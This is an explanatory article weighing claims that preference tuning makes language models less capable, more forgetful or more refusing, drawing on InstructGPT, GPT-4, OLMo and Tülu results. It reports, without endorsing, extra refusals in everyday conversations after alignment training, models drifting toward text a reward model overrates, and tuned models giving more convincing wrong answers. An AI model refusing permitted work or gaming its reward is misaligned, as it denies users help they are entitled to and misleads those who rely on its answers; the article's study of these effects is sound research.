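# Which popular claims about the side effects of preference tuning hold up

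## What preference tuning is and how a side effect can be traced to it

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements of which of two or more answers to a prompt is better. It is one of several steps that turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to 2017 experiments in which people compared clips of Atari games and a program learned to play from their choices. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, at first for tasks such as summarising, and OpenAI credited it when announcing ChatGPT in 2022.

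Critics, users and many researchers say that preference tuning makes models less capable, less varied, more long-winded and worse at judging their own certainty, and that it teaches them only style. These are all claims about cause. A tuned model may well be blander than the model it came from, but preference tuning is only one of the changes its developers made, so the blandness may have another cause.

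### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model after pretraining on text and before any training to act as an assistant. It predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and it continues a question as it would any other text. Lambert gives the example of prompting Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Post-training is everything developers do to turn a base model into an assistant.

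Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but the loss is computed only on the answer's tokens. Developers wrap each example in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and prompts to the finished assistant need the same markers.

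Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the pipeline that later work built on. They started from OpenAI's GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, whose example answers went into an SFT set of about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked four to nine model-written answers to each of another 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six preference pairs, and ranking nine yields 36.

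The pairs were used to train a reward model, which is a language model modified to return a single score for a prompt and an answer. Training treats the difference between two answers' scores as the log-odds that a labeller would prefer the higher-scoring one, so a difference of one point corresponds to a 73 per cent chance and a difference of two points to 88 per cent. The labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, so even a flawless reward model would contradict many individual judgements.

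In the last step the SFT model answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO shifted the model towards answers with higher scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its objective is to find the model π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where

- x is a prompt, and y is an answer to it that the model in training has written;
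- π is that model, regarded as a probability distribution over possible answers;
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and E[ ] is the average over prompts and sampled answers;
- π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from which training started;
- KL( π ‖ π₀ ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the answers that π gives, and is zero when the two models are identical;
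- β is a number, chosen by the developer, that sets the price of moving away from π₀.

The KL penalty subtracts 2.3β (β times the natural logarithm of ten) from the reward each time the model gives an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was in the starting model. The answer's reward has to be high enough to make up for this. Developers add the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model trained on the score alone drifts towards text that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues used the SFT model as the starting model, so the penalty kept the tuned model near the SFT model and did nothing to reverse what SFT had already changed in the base model.

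Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, needs neither the separate reward model that RLHF uses nor a training loop that keeps generating fresh answers. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the reward gap between two answers depends only on how much more or less probable each has become relative to π₀. A developer can compute those shifts directly from the model and its frozen copy, so the training formula can use them in place of a reward model's scores. For each pair, DPO widens the gap between the preferred answer's shift and the rejected answer's, with the largest corrections where the model still has the order wrong. DPO has the same goal as RLHF, but standard DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, many of them from other models. Lambert also describes how DPO can lower the probability of both answers, as long as the rejected one falls further, and the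 probability they lose goes to text that nobody has judged.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses algorithms similar to those of RLHF, but a checking program replaces the reward model, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. If the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, the program extracts the final answer and returns 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else. For code, it runs tests. Many developers also drop the KL penalty in RLVR, since a correct sum is harder to fake than a high score from a reward model.

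*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced RLVR as a final stage after SFT and DPO, and OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 keep that order. An oddity in the finished model may therefore come from a stage that used no preferences. Other pipelines make the effects of preference tuning harder to isolate because they have no pair of checkpoints that differ only by preference tuning. DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, ends with a run that mixes verifiable rewards with preference reward models, and several 2026 recipes train a set of specialist models and then distil them into one (nine specialists in the case of Kimi K3, according to Lambert).

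### Three ways to test a claim

A researcher who suspects that preference tuning makes models less inventive might ask a base model and its released chat version for 100 bakery names each. If the base model produced 80 different names and the chat model 12, the preference stage could have caused the gap, but so could the SFT examples, RLVR or the chat template, which also separate the two models.

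A researcher can narrow the search by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Suppose the developer also published checkpoints from after SFT and after DPO, and the researcher counts 30 different names from the first and 15 from the second. Most of the loss then happened before preference tuning began, and DPO halved the number of names that remained. This comparison isolates the stage but cannot separate the method from its data. If whoever judged the pairs disliked puns, the same algorithm with a different judge might have left all 30 names in place. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, a 2026 study of public checkpoints, calls its own stage comparisons observational for this reason.

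To separate the effect of the method from that of the data, a researcher has to train models for the purpose. The researcher trains two copies of the SFT checkpoint on the same prompts and pairs of answers, with the same β and number of steps. Only the labels differ, with one set from a judge that favours plain names and the other from a judge that favours puns. If the first copy drops to 15 names and the second stays at 30, the labels caused the drop. The same design can test the effect of β, or compare DPO with RLHF, as long as only one factor changes at a time.

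Even when an experiment changes only one factor, chance can affect the result. Lambert and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter SFT model three times, changing only the random seed, and its average benchmark scores were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. A researcher who ran each condition only once could mistake a gap of that size for an effect of the factor being tested.

### The models that opened the pipeline

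Commercial developers rarely publish any checkpoints between the base model and the finished assistant, and often don't publish the base model either. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of chatbot advice, therefore could not trace its main finding to a training stage and turned to open checkpoints instead. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) attributes slow progress on a similar question to the shortage of models with a checkpoint at each stage, and names OLMo as a notable exception.

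Three model families from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, did most to change this. Ai2 released Tülu 3 in November 2024 with separate SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints at 8 and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B), along with the post-training data and code. Lambert and colleagues noted that, at that time, none of the top 50 models on the public ranking Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data. Ai2 added a 405B version in January 2025, again with a checkpoint for each stage. But Tülu 3 builds on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data is not public. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) accompanied the release of OLMo 2's full training data, including the pretraining data, along with the code, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints.

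*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three branches released from one base model. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and both pass through SFT, DPO and RLVR. RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to RLVR, which gives researchers a model trained with reinforcement learning but no preference tuning. Other developers have begun to release models from intermediate training stages too. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a family from outside Ai2 with public checkpoints from every major stage.

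A before-and-after comparison now takes a download and some computing time. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists complete chains from base model through SFT and DPO to the final model for OLMo 2 at four sizes and for Olmo 3 at 7B, all freely available. Fully released models also let outside researchers change one factor in a real training pipeline, which they could not do with a closed model. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) studied what trace a single document leaves in a model. They re-ran an official 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B in the original data order, swapped in chosen documents at 0.2 per cent of the positions, and used Ai2's own run as the control. They then put both models through the same SFT, DPO and RLVR, with identical data, order and seeds.

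Evidence from the open families is biased toward DPO, which they use for their preference stage, while many of the popular claims concern RLHF with a reward model. One exception is a public pipeline from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects, which includes SFT, DPO and PPO checkpoints and so allows a direct comparison.

### Data, scale and evaluation

A confound is something that changes along with the factor under study and could explain the result instead. Three confounds recur in the evidence on preference tuning, and using open checkpoints does not automatically remove any of them.

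The most serious difficulty in tracing a side effect is the source of the preference data. People ranked the answers for InstructGPT, the model of Ouyang and colleagues. For most Tülu 3 pairs, four models drawn from a pool answered each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random lower-scoring answer the rejected one. Olmo 3 relied heavily on pairs in which a 32B Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a 0.6B Qwen model wrote the rejected one. If a model tuned on such pairs turns out wordy, the cause may be the larger Qwen model's style or the bias of a judge like GPT-4, which Lambert describes as favoring long answers and text like its own, with human feedback contributing little.

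SFT data varies just as much. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the Think and Instruct branches of Olmo 3, which go through the same kinds of stage with different data, and found that variety disappeared at different stages in each. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's SFT starts from Think's SFT checkpoint, but it is still good evidence against blaming a method before checking its training data. The base model can also make a side effect harder to trace. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the later part of base-model training, so their base model had been trained on assistant-like text before post-training began.

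Model size is the second confound. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that, on the same story-writing task, SFT narrowed the output most in OLMo 2 7B, but DPO did in OLMo 2 13B. The stage that appears responsible therefore depends on which size is tested. The effect of size is also hard to isolate because developers adjust the training recipe for larger models. For example, Tülu 3 8B was trained on 271,409 preference pairs and the 70B model on 334,302, from a somewhat different mix of sources.

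Evaluation is the third, and the prompt can affect its results. A base model seldom answers a bare question reliably, so researchers first show it a few worked examples, which can influence the answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) therefore runs each base model twice, once with lists and emphasis in the examples and once with the same content in plain text. Tuned models depend on their chat template instead. When Lambert and colleagues trained with five different templates on an early version of their SFT data, the average score ranged from 51.6 to 53.0.

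Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended value for the base model is 1.0. Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most probable next token. Using the same temperature for every model keeps the comparison controlled, but it probably understates how varied the base model's output is in normal use.

The scoring method can make tuning appear to have a side effect when it has none. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can read off the probability that the model assigns to each letter, or have the model write an answer and search the text for the letter. Base models usually get the probability test and tuned models the written one, so comparing their scores is a poor way to show that tuning made the model worse. A model can also fail the written test by giving the right answer in an unexpected format. Open-ended answers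 need a judge, often another language model whose ratings are influenced by length and style. The choice of metric also matters, since a count of distinct phrases and a measure of distinct meanings can move in opposite directions on the same answers. Lambert reports that most post-training scores in the Olmo 3 project had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points even when the whole setup was unchanged, so a one-point drop on a single benchmark is weak evidence of a side effect.

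## The claim that RLHF makes models less capable

Users who feel a chatbot has become duller often say its developer has "lobotomised" it, and they usually blame RLHF. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for a loss of measured ability caused by training a model to behave as its developers want. Such losses do occur, most clearly in small models and on tests far from the training data. But the best-known examples either have other possible causes or are based on measurements of something other than ability.

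### Where the claim came from

Ouyang and colleagues supplied the best early evidence. After RLHF, their InstructGPT models scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They called this an alignment tax and worried that it would give people a reason to prefer untuned models. But the same training made the largest model better at what customers asked for. Labellers preferred its answers to GPT-3's in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt.

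Many people also took a remark by Sébastien Bubeck, who had rare access to GPT-4 before its release, as confirmation that safety training damages a model. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran et al., 2023) describes Microsoft's experiments with an early version of GPT-4, which included asking it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing figures in code. In a talk at MIT in March 2023, Bubeck said that the unicorns had improved while OpenAI was developing the model, then got worse once OpenAI began training it for safety. But his remark concerned one prompt and several unreleased versions, and outsiders couldn't check what else had changed between them.

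In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, and the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Many readers took these figures as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

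Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, replied within days in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They pointed out that every number in the prime test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks. When they tried composite numbers, the March version called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite. The default guess had changed between versions, but neither version was working out the answer.

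The programming test had a similar flaw. The June version had started wrapping its code in the punctuation that makes a chat window display a code block, which stopped the code from running. Chen, Zaharia and Zou had not checked whether the code inside was correct. When they later removed the wrapping, the June version solved more problems than the March version.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability, what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, what it does with a particular prompt. A company whose software depends on unwrapped code can reasonably complain when the behaviour changes. But the study did not show a loss of capability, and it could not have attributed one to RLHF, because OpenAI had not disclosed how the two versions' training differed.

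### InstructGPT's losses and their repair

InstructGPT's lower scores are better evidence because Ouyang and colleagues published results for GPT-3 and for three kinds of tuned model. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
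| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, judging what a passage implies (% correct) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

RLHF cost the model almost 18 points on SQuAD and 13 on translation, while its RTE score rose by nearly 10.

The SFT and RLHF models in the table differ in their supervised training as well as in preference tuning, so the gap between their scores does not isolate the effect of preference tuning. Ouyang and colleagues trained the table's SFT models for 16 passes over the example answers, but started RLHF from a separate set trained for two passes with 10 per cent pretraining text mixed in. SFT can also lower scores by itself. On DROP without worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8 and the RLHF model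 13.1, so the SFT model showed most of the same loss without any preference tuning.

The scoring method probably exaggerated the larger losses. F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer. One DROP question asks which age group was the second largest in a city, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". The answer "The age group 25 to 44 had the second most people" is correct but scores only 0.5, because six of its nine words (leaving out "the") are not in the reference. BLEU, the translation score, also measures overlap with a reference text. A model trained to answer customers in full sentences will tend to lose points on both.

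HellaSwag avoids this problem because the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to four ready-made continuations. RLHF lowered the HellaSwag score by only 3 points. This suggests that much of the loss on SQuAD and translation came from how the model phrased its answers, though phrasing cannot explain the smaller drop on HellaSwag.

Ouyang and colleagues removed most of the tax by continuing to train on pretraining text during RLHF. They added a term to the objective, which became

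E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ ) + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

where

- z is a passage drawn at random from the data used to pretrain GPT-3;
- log π(z) is the logarithm of the probability that the model in training gives to that passage, so the term rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well;
- γ is the weight of the new term, which they set to 27.8.

Each training step applied the sum of two updates, one computed from the reward and the other from pretraining passages. Training used eight of these passages for every answer that the reward model scored.

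With worked examples in the prompt, this brought SQuAD scores back to GPT-3's level, raised HellaSwag scores above it, and recovered about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation. Labellers liked the answers about as much as before. It helped less without worked examples, where the DROP score rose only from 13.1 to 15.2, far below GPT-3's 27.5.

A stronger KL penalty did not work nearly as well. On their 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient β to 100 times its usual value and measured the distance from GPT-3 instead of the SFT model. Scores on SQuAD and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to the model's answers to its training prompts, which were customer requests and over 96 per cent English, so it does little to stop the model changing on French sentences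 that never come up in training. A random sample of pretraining text covers far more of what the model could do before RLHF.

The repair's success doesn't show what the model had lost, because either of two effects would raise the F1 score. Pretraining text could have preserved the ability to read a passage closely, or it could equally have preserved the habit of continuing a prompt in the same terse style as its examples.

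### GPT-4 before and after post-training

GPT-4's users could not compare the base model with the tuned model, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives both models' results on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and exam sections. The base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the tuned model 74.0 per cent.

The prompts contained worked examples with explanations, and the model wrote its own explanation before choosing a letter. OpenAI left out essays and other free-response questions because its way of posing them would probably have favoured a model trained to follow instructions. The test therefore helped the base model show what it could do, which is the right approach for testing whether tuning destroyed an ability.

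Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3 to 71.7 per cent, and AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0 to 76.7 per cent. The microeconomics exam had only 30 questions, so the fall amounts to four answers. A 12-point rise on the AMC 12, a school mathematics competition, amounts to three answers out of 25. The tuned model did better on 13 exams and worse on 15, much as we would expect if luck caused most of the differences. OpenAI's average gives a 25-question exam the same weight as one with 1,080 questions. Weighting the results by number of questions puts the tuned model about 0.2 points behind instead of 0.3 ahead, but neither difference is meaningful.

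The drop on the longest exam is harder to put down to luck. On 1,080 questions from a self-assessment programme for doctors, the score fell from 77.9 to 74.7 per cent, or about 35 fewer correct answers. Scores on the next three longest exams, all on wine theory for sommeliers, rose by 2 to 3 points. If RLHF did make GPT-4 less capable, the loss may have been specific to medicine.

Nori, King and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft found a similar gap in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*. They compared the base model with the public release on practice material for the United States medical licensing exam and on several other medical tests. They put the base model's lead at 3 to 5 per cent. On one set of American licensing-style questions with four options, the base model scored 86.1 per cent and the released model 81.4. The released model scored higher in only one comparison,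 on professional medicine questions with worked examples.

Refusals cannot explain this gap, because Nori and colleagues raised the probability of the valid answer letters so much that the model had to choose one, even if it would otherwise have advised the user to see a doctor.

The prompt format may explain part of the gap. The base model received a plain document that broke off just before the answer letter, which suits a program that continues text, while the released model received the same question reworked as a conversation. Across the 18 sets of questions, the base model led by an average of 3.7 points when the prompt contained no worked examples and by 2.5 points when it contained five. Five examples about other patients can teach a model very little medicine, but they can show it the format, so about a third of the gap seems to come from presentation.

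Another possible explanation is that the model had to answer with a letter immediately, whereas in OpenAI's exams it could reason first. Nori and colleagues tried step-by-step reasoning on one of the licensing exams and saw no benefit, which is evidence against this explanation. The most reasonable reading is therefore that GPT-4 lost 2 or 3 points on medical questions. Any part of its post-training could have caused the loss, since neither OpenAI nor Microsoft reported results for a checkpoint between the base model and the released one.

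### Model size and the price of reward

GPT-4 and InstructGPT were both very large for their time, and researchers who tuned smaller models often saw bigger losses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied the same RLHF method to Anthropic models of various sizes, up to 52 billion parameters. They averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. RLHF lowered the average for small models, severely in some cases. For the 13B and 52B models, it raised the average when the prompt contained no worked examples and left the average unchanged when it did. The large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, which measures recall of facts.

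Anthropic's pipeline had no SFT stage with human-written answers, so the usual suspicion that SFT was responsible does not apply. But the small and large models differed in more than size. Bai and colleagues noted that their feedback came from conversations with 52B models. The large models were therefore learning from judgements of text much like their own, which the small models could not have written. The test prompts also listed the answer options, a format that tended to help large models and hurt small ones. The results are good evidence that RLHF can make small models less capable without doing the same to large ones, but weaker evidence that size itself is the reason.

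The gains in the large models look more like better use of existing ability than new ability. RLHF helped only when the prompt had no worked examples, which suggests that the training served as a substitute for them. The programming results also support this interpretation. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models already trained on Python code, using conversations that contained almost no code. The 52B model then solved more problems on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, whether it had one attempt or 100. But the model without RLHF did slightly better still when the researchers put a suitable prompt with a couple of code examples before each task.

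Besides model size, the loss can depend on how far a developer pushes the training. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked test scores during preference tuning. They first trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on example conversations, then tuned it on Anthropic's preference data. They mainly used a simple form of RLHF in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model learns to imitate it. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension declined steadily, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

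Lin and colleagues measured every loss from the SFT model, so their result isolates the preference stage, which InstructGPT's published scores do not. The choice of data and scoring could still have contributed to the losses. The preference data consists of conversations in which people judged helpfulness and harmlessness, so training on it did little to preserve the model's French. The translation and reading tests used BLEU and F1, which penalise correct answers that use unexpected words. Given Bai and colleagues' results, one would also expect a loss in a model as small as 3B.

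Lin and colleagues then compared ways of reducing the tax, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and training only a small set of added parameters. All of them helped, but all gave up some reward. The best compromise was also one of the simplest. They took the model from before RLHF and the model from after it, and set each weight somewhere between its two values:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

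Here θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights before and after RLHF, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The developer can choose α after training and try other values without training the model again.

Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation, based on a simplified model, for why averaging two networks works. Two versions of a network that perform related tasks rely on partly different features of the text. Their average can draw on both sets of features, which are unlikely to fail together. The benefit should be greatest in the layers nearest the input, which represent things every task needs, such as word meanings. When they averaged only those layers, both the reward and the test scores improved.

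Averaging also did better on two of three benchmarks than InstructGPT's remedy of mixing pretraining text into the tuning, even when Lin and colleagues used up to four times as much pretraining text as preference data. Their sample was about 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, which may have been too little to protect everything the model had learned. On Zephyr-7B-β, a model with 7 billion parameters tuned by DPO, a version of averaging with separate values of α for three groups of layers raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2, and the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1 to 9.3 per cent. These improvements are small, but they came without any drop in measured helpfulness, so developers have little reason to accept the full loss of capability from tuning.

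### Scores at each stage of open models

The open model families allow a more direct test. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing*, measured accuracy at four points in the training of OLMo 2 7B and of Tülu 3.1 8B, an update of Tülu 3. They used 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems and MATH500 competition mathematics, while MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro cover academic subjects. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

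| Model and test | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 32.4 | 65.9 | 82.2 | 88.2 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 15.7 | 30.6 | 45.1 | 48.8 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B, MMLU | 41.5 | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.8 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 25.3 | 33.8 | 39.7 | 38.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B, GSM8K | 30.8 | 61.4 | 74.9 | 75.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B, MATH500 | 14.3 | 22.2 | 31.7 | 32.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU | 35.8 | 49.9 | 56.2 | 56.3 |
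| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU-Pro | 15.0 | 25.9 | 27.3 | 28.6 |

DPO raised the score in all eight comparisons with SFT. The mathematics gains of 9.5 to 16.3 points are far too large to be sampling error on 200 questions. Some of the gains on MMLU and MMLU-Pro are small enough to be noise, and so are the two slight falls between DPO and Tülu's final model. These models are also small by current standards, so a model doesn't need 13 billion parameters to avoid scoring lower on such tests after preference tuning.

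The rise from base model to SFT is less informative because Zhu and colleagues asked for written answers with a justification, and much of the rise probably comes from learning to answer in that form. The comparison between SFT and DPO is fairer, since both checkpoints have learned to act as assistants.

The preference data most likely explains the contrast with InstructGPT. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted text written for them, so open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent of the prompts on which labellers ranked answers. Classification and question answering made up only about 18 per cent. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o's grades took truthfulness into account, so a correct solution had a good chance of becoming the preferred answer, and DPO could then shift the model towards a stronger model's way of solving the problem. Preference tuning on such data is partly training in mathematics.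 These scores show that the method doesn't have to lower ability, but not what it would do with preferences about tone or politeness.

Zhu and colleagues also looked for a drawback that would not show up in accuracy. They had three language models judge whether an answer was correct, once from the answer alone and once with its justification. On GSM8K, the judges accepted some of Tülu's wrong answers when they saw only the answer. When they also saw the justification, they rejected 72 per cent of these after SFT and 60 per cent after DPO. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference tuning makes wrong answers more convincing.

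Another explanation is that DPO had already corrected the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones. The change was also much smaller on MATH500 and slightly in the opposite direction on MMLU. The result is a reason to check a tuned model's mistakes more carefully, but it doesn't show that the model reasons less well.

### Refusal and inability

A tuned model may decline to answer a question that it could have answered, and a test that gives no credit for declining will count this as a failure. InstructGPT's results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, show how large the effect can be. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the largest model trained by RLHF without pretraining text mixed in gave answers that were both true and informative 75 per cent of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues instead told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless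 it was completely certain, that share fell to 38 per cent, although the share of true answers rose from 76 to 88 per cent. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so the lower score does not reflect a loss of knowledge.

Refusal probably doesn't explain InstructGPT's drops in performance on SQuAD and translation. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when judging the training data, and had not yet tried to teach the model to refuse. Refusal matters more for recent models, whose developers train them to refuse some requests.

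In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) measured capability and refusals in a controlled comparison at OpenAI. They trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. One received only OpenAI's standard reinforcement-learning data. For the other, they replaced 5 per cent of that data with synthetic conversations and rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The reward came from written criteria for each conversation, so this was not strictly preference tuning, but it does test the wider belief that training a model to behave well makes it less capable.

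The model with the added alignment training scored higher on all four measures of ability:

- On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 76.2 per cent against 71.5.
- On SWE-Bench Pro, which uses realistic software engineering tasks, it scored 30.5 per cent against 23.4.
- On problems from a Harvard-MIT mathematics tournament it led by 4.8 points, and on instruction following by 1.2, but both leads were within the margin of error.

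A 7-point gain in software engineering is surprising from data aimed at good conduct, and some of it may be due to chance differences between training runs, since the experiment compared only one model on each side. If the standard data or an earlier stage of training had already made both models less capable, the comparison would not reveal it. The experiment does show that a developer can give part of a fixed training budget to alignment without a visible loss on demanding tests.

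Refusals did increase. On the alignment tests, many of which include requests a model should refuse, the refusal rate rose from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent. In everyday conversations it rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent, or about one more refusal in every 83 conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model had refused, the one with alignment training still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. Someone who relies on the model every day would notice the extra refusals and could easily mistake them for a loss of ability, even though the model's scores in science and programming went up.

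## The claim that tuned models forget what they knew

A steady benchmark average, such as GPT-4's before and after post-training, does not rule out forgetting. A model that can no longer give the date of a treaty but has improved at algebra may score the same as before. Comparisons of individual answers show that post-training turns many right answers into wrong ones. Showing that the model has lost the knowledge behind those answers is much harder. Few of the experiments isolate the effect of preference tuning.

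### Losses and gains behind a flat score

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, put the same questions to a model before and after training. They count a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before and wrongly after. They call the reverse "backward transfer", because later training has improved the answer to an old question. An invented test of 100 questions, each with four options, shows why they count the two separately:

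| | Right after training | Wrong after training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before training | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Wrong before training | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The model scores 70 both times, although the result changed on 30 questions.

Some of those changes are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. With four options, guessing produces three wrong answers for every lucky one, so 30 wrong answers before training imply about 10 lucky ones. The share of all questions that should go from right to wrong by chance is

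(1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b)

where

- a is the model's accuracy before training;
- b is its accuracy after training;
- k is the number of options per question.

In the invented test, this comes to 3 questions, which leaves 12 real losses. Only 60 of the model's 70 correct answers reflected knowledge, so it lost a fifth of that knowledge.

Harmon and colleagues applied the method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. These are some of their results, as percentages of all questions after the correction for chance:

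| Type of training | Resulting model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
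| Reasoning training of an Instruct model, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning training of an Instruct model, much data | OpenThinker2 32B | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Reasoning training of an Instruct model, much data | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |

Llama 3.1 8B is a real model that shows the same pattern as the invented table. Its overall score barely moved, but more than a fifth of the questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Random variation between runs probably explains only a little of this. In INTELLECT-2, a 32B model that further training seems to have left almost unchanged, 1.3 per cent of the questions changed from right to wrong and 1.4 per cent from wrong to right.

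Instruction tuning, here meaning all the training between the base model and the released Instruct model, usually brought more gains than losses. Larger Qwen models lost somewhat less than smaller ones. Reasoning training from a base model brought larger gains, especially in mathematics and logic. Results varied widely when developers gave an Instruct model a lot of further reasoning data. Harmon and colleagues could not find a single factor that explained the variation, although a broad mix of subjects seemed to help.

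The losses that look most alarming are in categories that are not the best tests of textbook facts. Qwen2.5 14B lost 23.4 per cent and gained 5.1 in the category labelled "Knowledge", which combines general-knowledge questions with a task about counting objects and a reading test based on short stories. Llama lost 25.3 per cent in "Culture", which consists of one task on sports and another on recommending films. Questions on history, law and similar subjects test textbook facts better, and on these Qwen lost 5.3 per cent and gained 5.6. In science and technology it lost 4.5 per cent and gained 10.4.

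The prompts also differed. Base models received worked examples, and on MMLU they had to answer without reasoning first, whereas the tuned models reasoned before answering. This difference probably inflates the gains in mathematics. Some of the losses come from formatting. Models trained on code sometimes buried the answer in a program, or gave a number when the test required a letter. Harmon and colleagues accept that their measure may count knowledge as forgotten when the model still has it but the test failed to draw it out.

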